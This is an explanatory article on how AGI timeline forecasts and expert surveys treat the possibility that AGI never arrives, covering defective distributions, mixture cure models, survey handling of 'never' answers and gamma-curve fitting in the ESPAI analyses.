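# How published AGI timeline forecasts handle the possibility that AGI never arrives

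## Timeline distributions and the probability of never

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Nobody knows when or whether such a system will arrive, so forecasters tend to publish probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single year. A forecast of this kind is called a timeline distribution, and it can be written as a function F(t) that gives the probability that AGI has arrived by time t. The limit of this function, F(∞), is the probability that AGI ever arrives. In most fitted curves, F(∞) is 100%. The forecaster may believe that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, or the 100% may be a by-product of the formula behind the curve.

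The curves come from expert surveys, community forecasts and compute-based models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes all three. Language models drafted most of its text under human direction. Survey teams ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. Community platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool many participants' predictions and reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices. Compute-based models project when developers will have as much computing power as an anchor, typically an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The most influential of these models, Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), had a median around 2050. The review reports that the Metaculus median was near 2033 in early 2026.

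Those dates do not all refer to the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers, sets a higher bar and sets it twice. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, word the questions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help could do any task at lower cost and to a higher standard than people. The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), applies the same test to every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, so machines that could do the work but that nobody employs still count. (The RAND review muddles this when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.)

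In the 2023 survey, the aggregate curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). One would expect nearly the same date for both, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. The gap persists in the newest edition, whose answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives its dates as 2042 and 2098.

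### From a few answers to a curve

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are three points on F(t), the cumulative probability that AGI has arrived by year t. With straight lines between them, the probability by 2030 is 25% plus three sevenths of the next 25 percentage points, or about 36% (own calculation).

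Reading the graph in the other direction, from a probability to a date, gives a quantile. The 25% quantile of this forecast is 2027, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2034.

The ESPAI team asks each respondent for three points on a probability distribution, using one of two question types. Half the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, which ask in how many years the chance of arrival will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed-years questions, which ask for the chance of arrival within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides the remaining analysis into fitting a continuous distribution to each response (ESPAI uses a gamma distribution) and aggregating the results. He notes that both steps require judgement.

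A curve also implies a hazard, which is the chance of arrival in the next year, given none so far:

h(t) = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

With linear interpolation again, the blog forecast's cumulative probability rises by 25/11, or about 2.3, percentage points a year between 2034 and 2045. In the first of those years, 50 points remain, so the hazard is 4.5%. In the last, 27.3 remain, and the hazard is 8.3% (own calculation). The hazard nearly doubles even though the yearly gain is constant, because the remaining probability shrinks.

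A quarter of the probability is left over after 2045. This is residual mass, the probability beyond the last date a forecaster reports. The blog attributes it partly to the chance of being "fundamentally wrong about everything", but the three numbers don't show how much of it belongs to AGI arriving in 2060, in the year 3000 or never.

### Curves that stop short of 100%

Two people could accept all three points and still disagree about the rest of the curve. Suppose Anna's curve climbs to 100% by 2100, which makes it a proper distribution. Ben's climbs to 80% by 2050 and then stays flat, so it is a defective distribution, and the missing 20% is its never-mass, 1 − F(∞). Both curves are consistent with everything the forecasts have published for dates up to 2045.

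A distribution called "defective" is still mathematically sound. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) shows that every defective distribution becomes an ordinary one, with a total of 100%, once "never" counts as a possible arrival time located at infinity. Ben has assigned all his probability, including some to "never", which has no date.

The hazard makes the difference between the two curves easier to judge. Write S(t) = 1 − F(t) for the probability of no arrival by t. In continuous time the hazard is the rate at which −log S(t) grows, the form in which Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, use it, so that

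S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from now until t.

If H grows without limit, S falls to zero and the curve is proper. Any constant hazard above zero has this effect, so even at 0.1% a year AGI is certain to arrive eventually. Never-mass requires a hazard that declines fast enough for its total over all future time to stay finite. For example, a hazard that starts at 5% a year and halves every 20 years adds up to 0.05 × 20 / ln 2 = 1.44, which leaves a never-mass of exp(−1.44), or about 24% (own calculation). Statisticians call this a defective Gompertz curve. A forecaster who fits a curve that must reach 100% therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the total hazard is infinite.

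### The mixture cure model

A simpler way to leave room for never is to separate the question of whether from the question of when:

F(t) = πG(t)

Here π is the probability that the milestone arrives at any time, and G is a proper distribution of dates, on the assumption that it does arrive. The never-mass is 1 − π. This is the mixture cure model, and it comes from survival analysis of cancer patients: as Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, recount, Boag proposed it in 1949 because treatment had permanently cured some patients, who would never die of the disease. In his data on 121 women with breast cancer the curve of deaths levels off at about 70%, which suggests a cured share of roughly 30%. (Readers who go to that literature should watch the letters. Maller and colleagues write p for what is π here, while Putter and Andersen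 use π for the cured share, which is the reverse.)

In medical use, π is a proportion of patients. According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), the model is best understood as describing such proportions, not as a tool for classifying individual patients. AGI either arrives or it doesn't, and we have no population of comparable worlds in which to count how often it does, so π in an AGI forecast is a degree of belief. A forecaster with π = 0.8 regards four-to-one odds in favor of AGI eventually arriving as fair, although nobody who bet on "never" could ever collect.

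Putter and Andersen dislike cure models even in medicine, and one of their reasons also applies to AGI. "Cured" means only that an event doesn't happen, and they would rather ask what happens to the patient instead, such as death from another cause. Forecasters can similarly ask what would prevent AGI. It could be impossible to build, governments could ban it permanently, or a catastrophe could end the research. Without such a list, a value of π is hard to dispute or revise. The list also depends on how the milestone question is worded. ESPAI respondents answer the HLMI question on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out a research-ending catastrophe, but the FAOL question has no such instruction. The same person could therefore consistently hold a different π for each.

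### Converting quantiles

Once π is below 1 there are two medians to keep apart. The conditional median is the median of G, the date by which arrival is as likely as not if AGI arrives at all. The unconditional median is the date at which total probability reaches 50%. The rule that connects them takes two lines. To find the date at which total probability reaches p, set

πG(t) = p, and so G(t) = p/π.

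The unconditional p-quantile is the p/π quantile of G. Since G cannot exceed 1, no such date exists when p is greater than π. When p equals π, the unconditional curve approaches that level without reaching it, unless G has a last possible date. Conversely, the q-quantile of G is the date at which the unconditional probability reaches πq. Rodrigues, Borges and Santos (2021) needed this reverse step in *A defective cure rate quantile regression model for male breast cancer data* to find survival times for the patients who had not been cured. They had to rewrite their defective curve as a mixture before those quantiles were well defined.

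For a worked example, let G have a median of 20 years and a constant hazard, so that G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). Solving πG(t) = p for t gives

t = −20 × log₂(1 − p/π).

The table applies this formula with π = 1, 0.8 and 0.4 (own calculation).

| Total probability reached | Years from now, π = 1 | Years from now, π = 0.8 | Years from now, π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 8.3 | 10.8 | 28.3 |
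| 50% | 20.0 | 28.3 | no such date |
| 75% | 40.0 | 80.0 | no such date |
| 90% | 66.4 | no such date | no such date |

With π = 0.8, the median falls where G reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which takes 28.3 years. The one-in-five chance that AGI never arrives delays the median by about eight years. It barely changes the 10% date, doubles the wait for 75%, and removes the 90% date. This is a problem for a fixed-probabilities survey, because a respondent who holds this view has no number to enter for 90%.

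With π = 0.4, the same division gives 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so there is no median. The forecaster can still truthfully report a conditional median of 20 years. Anyone who overlooks the word "conditional" will think AGI is as likely as not within 20 years, when the total probability by then is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. As π falls, the unconditional median moves further into the future before it ceases to exist. It is 52 years away at π = 0.6 and 113 years away at 0.51, and there is none at 0.5.

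Some forecasters condition on arrival before a stated year rather than at any time. The same rule applies, with F at that year replacing π. The blog forecast has F(2045) = 75%, so its median conditional on arrival by 2045 is the date when total probability reaches 37.5%. On the straight-line version, that date is mid-2030, compared with an unconditional median of 2034. The headline date differs by more than three years even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same.

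The model also describes how belief ought to change while nothing happens. Given no arrival by time t, the probability that AGI will still come is

π(1 − G(t)) / (1 − πG(t)).

In the example with π = 0.8, the probability that AGI will ever arrive starts at 80% and falls to 0.4/0.6 = 67% after 20 years without AGI and to 0.05/0.25 = 20% after 80 years, because each year without AGI is weak evidence that it will never arrive. The yearly hazard therefore falls from 2.7% to 2.3% and then to 0.7%, although within G it stays at 3.4% (own calculation).

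### Why the mean is no use

People who work on AI often say things like "I have a two-year timeline" without specifying what the two years measure. If the speaker gives any probability to never, even one in a thousand, the mean waiting time is infinite, so the two years must measure something else. The mean waiting time equals the total area under S(t), and with never-mass 1 − π, S(t) never drops below 1 − π. The area over the first N years is therefore at least (1 − π) × N, which grows without limit as N does.

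Replacing "never" with a very large number does not give a useful average, because the result depends almost entirely on the number chosen. In the example with π = 0.8, the mean of G is 20/ln 2, or 28.9 years. Counting never as 1,000 years gives an overall mean of 0.8 × 28.9 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 223 years, and counting it as a million years gives about 200,023 (own calculation). The median is 28.3 years in both cases, because any number above 28.3 leaves it unchanged.

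A speaker who wants an average can give the conditional mean, which is the average over the cases in which AGI arrives, provided G has a finite mean. More often "two years" will be a median, the figure that ESPAI and Metaculus report, and then the listener needs to know whether it is conditional on AGI arriving. If it is, the unconditional median is 2.8 years when π = 0.8 and G has the same shape as in the example, but there is no unconditional median when π = 0.4.

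## What survey respondents mean by "never" and how it was recorded

A respondent who answers "never" when asked about AGI could mean any of four things. They may think AGI is impossible, because brains do something that machines can't or because the machines would always cost more than the workers they replace. They may think something will permanently prevent it, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide ban. They may expect it so late that they won't put a date on it, and "never" is the closest answer on the form. And if the survey asks for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 90%, they may mean only that the chance stays below 90%.

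The probability of "never" includes both the chance that AGI is impossible and the chance that it is permanently prevented. It excludes very late arrivals, such as one in the year 9000. A respondent who answers "never" when asked for the year by which AGI is 90% likely gives "never" a probability of at least 10%, but the answer doesn't show why. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 15% chance of being impossible has to answer "never" at 90%, even though most people would call that forecast aggressive.

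Some polls measure belief that AGI is impossible, which is narrower than belief that it will never arrive. The technology publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 3.9% of them (four people) said that AGI cannot be achieved. A researcher who thinks AGI is possible but expects governments to ban it for good would have had no reason to choose that answer.

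### What the wording rules out

The assumption in ESPAI's HLMI question, that science continues without major disruption, predates ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same words when they surveyed four groups of researchers, most of them computer scientists, in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than ESPAI's. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked people to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress".

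Both wordings exclude a catastrophe that ends research, but they differ on bans. A treaty that stops AI research isn't a global catastrophe, so under the 2011 wording a respondent should still allow for it. Under the later wording this is unclear, because physics and biology would continue and a respondent who supports the treaty might not call it negative.

ESPAI narrows the question further. Its milestones concern feasibility, so a society that could automate every job but chooses not to has still reached both HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues also tell respondents to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. For HLMI, "never" can then mean that it is impossible, that it arrives very late, or perhaps that it is banned. Respondents asked about FAOL get no instruction about disruption, so they should also allow for catastrophe.

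Grace and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason why the FAOL dates are so much later. Adamczewski gives enough points on the two aggregate curves for a rough test. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Suppose the two milestones are the same, and FAOL respondents only add a risk of permanent disruption that is independent of how fast AI would otherwise progress. Dividing the FAOL probability by the HLMI probability then gives the share of arrivals that disruption has not prevented. This share should fall over time, because a later arrival leaves more time for disruption to happen first. Instead it rises, from less than 0.4 in 2051 (20% divided by something over 50%) to 0.625 in 2110 (50% divided by 80%) (own calculation).

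So permanent disruption can't explain the gap by itself, unless the people with the shortest timelines also expect the most disruption. Temporary setbacks would fit the pattern better, and so would differences in what people picture when they read "tasks" and "occupations".

### The AI@50 poll

In July 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a three-day conference that celebrated the 1956 summer research project there and looked ahead to the field's next fifty years (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The organisers polled the audience with wireless voting devices. They never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the questions.

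In one poll, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty, or 41%, chose "never". Another fifty chose "more than 50 years", and the remaining 23 chose something sooner.

The 41% is the share of respondents who voted "never", not a probability that AGI never arrives. Each respondent had one vote and no way to express uncertainty. If respondents voted "never" exactly when they thought it more likely than not, the 50 who did so would each give it a probability between 50% and 100%, and the other 73 would each give it between 0% and 50%. The average probability could then be anywhere from 20% to 70% (own calculation).

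AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites warnings from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have read the question as partly about machine consciousness.

The other printed questions give some support to the second warning. When the organisers asked when we would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said "never". If those 110 were all among the 123 who voted on simulating intelligence, then at most 15 of the 50 "never" voters said "never" again, and at most 13 didn't vote on the brain question. So at least 22 people expected us to learn enough about the brain to simulate human thought, but denied that machines would ever simulate every aspect of human intelligence (own calculation). They probably objected to "every aspect", and some of them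 might have given a date for a machine that does most human jobs.

The Dartmouth voters could choose between "never" and "more than 50 years". Müller and Bostrom also reproduce the results of an early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, where the last category is "more than 50 years". Anyone in that poll who thought human-level machines were impossible was either counted with the people who expected them in 2030 or left out of the results.

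### Box, cutoff and placeholder

Later surveys used fixed-probabilities questions at 10%, 50% and 90%, but handled "never" in different ways. Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box next to a list of years that ended at 5000. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and let them type any number of years. The 2023 ESPAI also used a blank field, and some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" into it.

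| Survey | What the authors did with "never" | How many such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Left it out of the medians and means | 2, 7 and 28 of 170 at the 10%, 50% and 90% marks |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Read any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and discarded it | 15 of 164 people gave at least one |
| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI 2023) | Replaced it with 100,000,000 years | About 1% or fewer at each mark (own calculation, explained below) |

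Müller and Bostrom's best-known result is that the median respondent gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075. That median covers the 142 responses that named a year at the 90% mark and leaves out the 28 "never" answers. If we count "never" as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls between the 85th and 86th, at about the 60th percentile of the answers that named a year (85.5/142 ≈ 0.60). The new 90% median therefore can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later. The 50% median hardly changes, since there are only seven "never" answers at that mark and the new middle is at about the 52nd percentile (own calculation).

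Leaving out the "never" answers still gives a median of unconditional dates, because the remaining respondents were not told to assume that AGI arrives. The exclusion only removes the people with the most never-mass. The forecaster in the earlier example has a conditional median of 20 years. A never-mass of 5% moves that forecaster's 90% date from 66 to 85 years away, and a never-mass of 9% moves it to 130. At 10% the forecaster clicks "never" and drops out of the median (own calculation). If enough people in a group reach that point, the group's published 90% date can move earlier because its members have become more doubtful.

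Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey had no "never" box, so they needed a rule for which typed numbers to count as "never". They cite Müller and Bostrom for the figure of 5,000, but Müller and Bostrom's list ended at the calendar year 5000, just under 3,000 years away, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues set their limit at 5,000 years from the survey. A respondent who expected to wait 4,000 years would have had to click "never" (or misreport the date) in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues would have counted the same answer as an ordinary number.

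The rule correctly identified several respondents who explained in the comment box that their extreme numbers meant "never" or "not possible". But it misses anyone who entered 1,000 for the same reason, and it counts a sincere forecast of 6,000 years as "never".

The survey also shows that the doubt was mostly about AI doing nearly all tasks. All 15 people gave an answer above the limit for AI that can do 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do, whether by many specialised systems or by one broadly capable system. When the threshold was 90% of tasks, six did so for specialised systems and eight for a single one. Only five did so for specialised systems doing half of all tasks, and the other ten were willing to give dates. ESPAI's HLMI definition requires every task, so one would expect it to attract at least as many "never" answers as the 99% threshold.

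Very few respondents seem to have answered "never". Grace and colleagues don't say how many answers they replaced with 100,000,000 years, but Adamczewski's averages limit how many there could have been. For FAOL at the 90% mark, the median answer is 100 years and the mean is about 1.01 million. If a share s of the answers were 100,000,000 years, the mean would be at least s × 100,000,000, so s can be no more than 1.01%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.78% at the 50% mark and 0.51% at the 10% mark. For HLMI, the maximum is 0.46% at the 90% mark and effectively zero at the other two (own calculation).

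About half of the 774 FAOL respondents and half of the 1,714 HLMI respondents got the fixed-probabilities questions, so this comes to roughly four people in each group. The calculation assumes that the averages include the replaced values, as the enormous size of the averages suggests. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so readers can check the count.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of responses at the 90% mark were "never", compared with under 0.5% for HLMI in ESPAI 2023. Some of the difference must be real, because the surveys were separated by ten years of progress in AI and had different respondents. But the form probably matters too. Respondents can see that "never" is an acceptable answer when it has its own box, but may assume it isn't when they have to fill in a number of years. Some ESPAI respondents may have entered a large round number instead, and at least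 15% of those who gave a 90% date for FAOL put it 500 or more years away.

The ESPAI team also made a correction that affects very late answers. Some respondents had typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023 from every answer between 2000 and 3000. This is sensible in nearly every case, but anyone who really meant 2,500 years is recorded as having answered 477 years.

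The analysis records "never" as a date in the very distant future, so it assigns no probability to AGI never arriving. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the number they chose for this placeholder, as one would expect if so few respondents needed it.

The other half of the ESPAI sample could not answer "never" because they got the fixed-years questions, where the lowest possible answer was a 0% chance within 50 years (40 for HLMI). At least 15% of those asked about FAOL gave that answer. A respondent could choose it either because they expected full automation in year 51 or because they thought it was impossible. The average answer across everyone asked the fixed-years FAOL question was a 24.7% chance within 50 years, and the remaining 75.3% covers both later arrival and never.

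### Bounds from the box alone

Müller and Bostrom counted the "never" clicks separately at each mark, so their table gives limits on the average probability that respondents assigned to HLMI never arriving, without any fitted curve. If a respondent clicked "never" at the 90% mark, their probability that HLMI ever arrives is below 90%, so their probability of "never" is more than 10% and could be as high as 100%. If they gave a year instead, their probability of "never" is at most 10%. The same reasoning applies at the other two marks, where the dividing line is 50% for the 50% mark and 90% for the 10% mark.

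We need two assumptions to combine the answers at the 10%, 50% and 90% marks. The first is that the two people who clicked "never" at 10% also clicked it at 50% and 90%, and that the seven who clicked it at 50% are among the 28 who clicked it at 90%. Any consistent respondent would do this, since a probability that never reaches 10% can't reach 50% either. The second is that everyone who didn't click "never" gave a year. The 170 responses then fall into four groups (own calculation).

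| Clicked "never" at | Responses | Lowest possible never-mass | Highest possible never-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% | 50% |
| No mark | 142 | 0% | 10% |
| Average of all 170 | | 3.8% | 18.4% |

The averages in the last row are

(2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 21 × 0.1 + 142 × 0) / 170 = 6.4/170 = 3.8%

(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 21 × 0.5 + 142 × 0.1) / 170 = 31.2/170 = 18.4%.

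Of the 170 responses, 28 (about one in six) were "never", but only seven of the 170 (4%) put the chance of HLMI below one half. The other 21 "never" answers came from people who think HLMI is at least as likely as not. A news story could truthfully report that one in six experts answered "never", but most readers would take this to mean that one in six thinks HLMI won't happen.

Nearly half of the upper total, 14.2 out of 31.2, comes from people who did not click the box. Each of them could assign a probability of up to 10% to AGI never arriving without their answers revealing it. Also asking for the date by which they thought AGI was 99% likely to arrive would have reduced this uncertainty considerably.

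If some of the 142 respondents left the questions blank, each blank could raise the upper bound of 18.4% by about half a percentage point, because a person who gave no answer could have a never-mass of 100%. The lower bound of 3.8% assumes that respondents who chose "never" meant it literally. The list of years stopped at 5000, so a respondent who expected HLMI in the year 7000 could only choose "never". Strictly, then, the range from 3.8% to 18.4% is for the probability that HLMI does not arrive by the year 5000. The never-mass could be smaller than that, but not larger.

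Both figures also assume that science continues without major disruption. If d is the chance that a disruption permanently prevents HLMI, dropping this assumption changes the probability that HLMI never arrives from m to d + (1 − d)m. With d = 10%, the range becomes 13.4% to 26.5% (own calculation). The survey's answers can't be used to estimate d.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' counts allow only a looser version of the same calculation, because they don't separate the marks. For the 99% scenarios, we know only that 15 people gave "never" a probability between 10% and 100%. Another seven had blank or out-of-order answers for at least one scenario, so their probabilities could be anything. The lower bound on the mean is 15 × 0.1/164 = 0.9%, and the upper bound is (15 + 7 + 142 × 0.1)/164 = 22.1% (own calculation).

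Another answer in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire is hard to reconcile with the "never" clicks. Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this means HLMI is impossible, so all 30 should have clicked "never" at every probability mark. Only two people did so at 10%. At least 28 of the 30 therefore either skipped that question or named a year by which HLMI had a one in ten chance of existing. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. A literal reading would put the average never-mass at 17.6% or more, close to the top of the range, but the dates these people gave contradict it.

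All of this describes only the people who chose to answer, and Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from 549 invitations. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, refused, telling them he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". They went back to 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, which gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates. Three responses can't rule that out, though, and a few dozen people like Dreyfus could change the result. If one in ten of the 379 non-respondents thought HLMI was impossible, the lower bound for everyone invited would be (6.4 + 37.9)/549, or 8.1%, more than twice the figure for those who answered (own calculation).

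## The gamma curve fitted to three answers

ESPAI's published curves for HLMI and FAOL start from each respondent's three answers. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's answers, average the curves' probabilities year by year, and take the year in which the average passes 50% as the headline date. Respondents never see the curve fitted to their answers. If they think AGI may never arrive, the curve can't represent that belief, because a gamma curve's cumulative probability always approaches 100% over time.

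The formula for the gamma curve is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k)θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du.

The scale θ, in years, stretches or compresses the curve in time, and the shape k controls how it starts. The curve rises slowly at first and then steepens if k is above 1, but rises fastest at the start and then flattens if k is below 1. The constant Γ(k) depends only on k. As t grows without limit, the integral approaches Γ(k)θᵏ. The formula divides by this same quantity, so F(t) approaches 1 for every possible k and θ.

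A common alternative is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve:

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ).

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, μ is the logarithm of the median and σ sets the spread. Because ln t also grows without limit, though slowly, this curve approaches 100% too. The same result follows from the hazards, because both curves' total hazard over all future time is infinite. A gamma curve's yearly hazard settles at about 1/θ, while a lognormal curve's eventually falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total finite.

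To choose k and θ, the ESPAI team uses least squares. If the respondent gave probability pᵢ for year tᵢ, the fitted curve is the one with the smallest value of

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))².

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. This is true even when no one has raised the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### The headline dates

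| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | | 2042 | | 2098 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest round. But the 10% dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

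Some differences between rows come from data processing and question format rather than opinion. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) originally gave that year's HLMI date as 2059, and changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Question format has a much larger effect. In 2023, the forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among respondents given fixed-probabilities questions, and after 34 years among those given fixed-years questions. The published date weights the two groups equally.

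The newest round appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team had received 2,052 responses and removed people it had invited by mistake. The round's forecast dates may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. In 2024, Adamczewski wrote new analysis code for ESPAI, which AI Impacts planned to use for future rounds. The code lets an analyst change the type of curve, the measure of fit and the way the curves are combined. Treating the move from 2047 to 2042 as purely a change of opinion would require checking that the settings match, including the treatment of "never".

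### How well the gamma curve suits ordinary answers

Adamczewski complains that the earlier analyses never justified the gamma curve, but the median survey answers give it some support, at least for 2023. In the table below, each curve passes through the median answers for 10% and 50%, and the last two columns show when it reaches 90% (own calculation). For the lognormal curve, the number of years to 90% is the square of the number of years to 50%, divided by the number of years to 10%.

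| Median answers in years | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% on the gamma curve | 90% on the lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, 2016 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 176 | 200 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 112 | 122.5 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 53 | 80 |

A lognormal curve exactly fits the 2016 answers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The gamma curve does better on both sets of 2023 answers, and for HLMI it comes within three years of the median 90% date. These dates are medians of separate questions, so respondents may not have given any of the three combinations. Still, the gamma curve isn't an unreasonable choice for a typical respondent who gave three dates, but it becomes a problem when one of the dates is missing.

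### "Never" at the 90% mark

Suppose Clara answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. The ESPAI team would record "never" as 100,000,000 years.

The gamma curve (k ≈ 2.14, θ ≈ 33 years) and a lognormal curve (median 60 years, σ ≈ 0.86) both pass through her first two answers. Beyond those points, they give the following values (own calculation).

| Probability reached | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
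|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 60 years | 60 years |
| 75% | 95 years | 107 years |
| 90% | 135 years | 180 years |
| 99% | 228 years | 441 years |

Clara said the probability would never reach 90%. The gamma curve reaches 90% in 135 years, and the lognormal curve in 180. Her answers don't favor either date, because both come from the formula.

One might expect a recorded answer of 100,000,000 years to drag the gamma curve far to the right, but it has no effect. By that year the curve has been at practically 100% for almost all of the intervening time, so the squared error at the third point is

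(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

The errors at the other two points are zero, so the total error is 0.01, and no other gamma curve has a lower total. To get below 0.01, a curve would have to come within 10 percentage points of both of Clara's other answers, so it could give at most 20% at 20 years and at least 40% at 60. The probability on a gamma curve grows by a factor of at most 3ᵏ when the time triples, so it can double between those dates only if k is above 0.63. Any such curve gets close to 100% within a few thousand years at most, so its error at the third point is again 0.01 (own calculation).

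The size of the placeholder therefore makes no difference to Clara's curve. Using 1,000 years instead of 100,000,000 gives the same fit to many decimal places. Deleting her third answer and fitting only the first two would also give the same curve. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the placeholder, which is correct for a respondent like Clara. But that is because the fit ignores her "never", so the check can't show whether leaving room for "never" would have changed anything.

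An answer of a few hundred years does affect the fit. Emma gives the same first two answers as Clara but says 200 years for 90%. A compromise between her answers now reduces the squared error, and the least-squares fit has k ≈ 1.5 and θ ≈ 54 years, which gives a curve that reaches 90% after about 170 years (own calculation). Clara is more doubtful than Emma, yet her fitted curve reaches 90% about 35 years earlier.

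### "Never" at the 50% mark as well

David also answers 20 years for 10%, but he answers "never" for both 50% and 90%, so he thinks AGI will probably never arrive. In his case the placeholder does affect the result, because a curve that has reached 100% by year 100,000,000 misses the 50% answer by 50 points and the 90% answer by 10. Its squared error is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26.

The best gamma curve passes through 10% at 20 years and then tries to satisfy two incompatible demands, 50% and 90% in the same distant year. It goes halfway, to 70%, with an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To climb so slowly it needs k ≈ 0.126 and θ ≈ 2.6 billion years (own calculation). The curve gives these probabilities:

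| Years from now | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |
| 6.8 million | 50% |
| About 1 billion | 90% |

David's curve still rises towards 100%, but it is nearly flat and gives AGI only a 12% chance in the next century, so for practical purposes it represents his strong doubt well. The fit represents Clara less well because it completely erases mild doubt like hers.

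David's distant dates depend on the number of years that stands for "never". If that number were 1,000,000 instead of 100,000,000, his median would fall from about 6.8 million years to about 146,000, but his probability for the next century would rise only from 12% to 13% (own calculation). The choice therefore hardly affects a chart that ends in 2200.

Fitting software may not find David's best curve, because it usually starts from a guess and makes small changes as long as they reduce the error. If the starting curve reaches 100% within a few centuries, small changes to k and θ leave it at 100% in year 100,000,000, so the error at the two points there stays at 0.26. The software can then stop on a curve that passes through 10% at 20 years and climbs to near certainty soon afterwards, which is close to the opposite of what David said. A check on his fit should therefore start the search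 from several curves.

### Adamczewski's re-analysis

Adamczewski examined the gamma curve fitted to each respondent's answers in the 2023 survey. The typical fit was acceptable, but a sizeable minority were very poor. When a curve couldn't match all three answers, it often matched two almost exactly and missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%.

In his most striking example, a respondent put the chance of the milestone at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98% at that date. The difference is about ten percentage points, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1, an error by a factor of 777. The respondent had not typed "never", but had left a one in ten chance that the milestone would take longer than 150 years, and the fitting removed nearly all of it. This is close to what happens to Clara.

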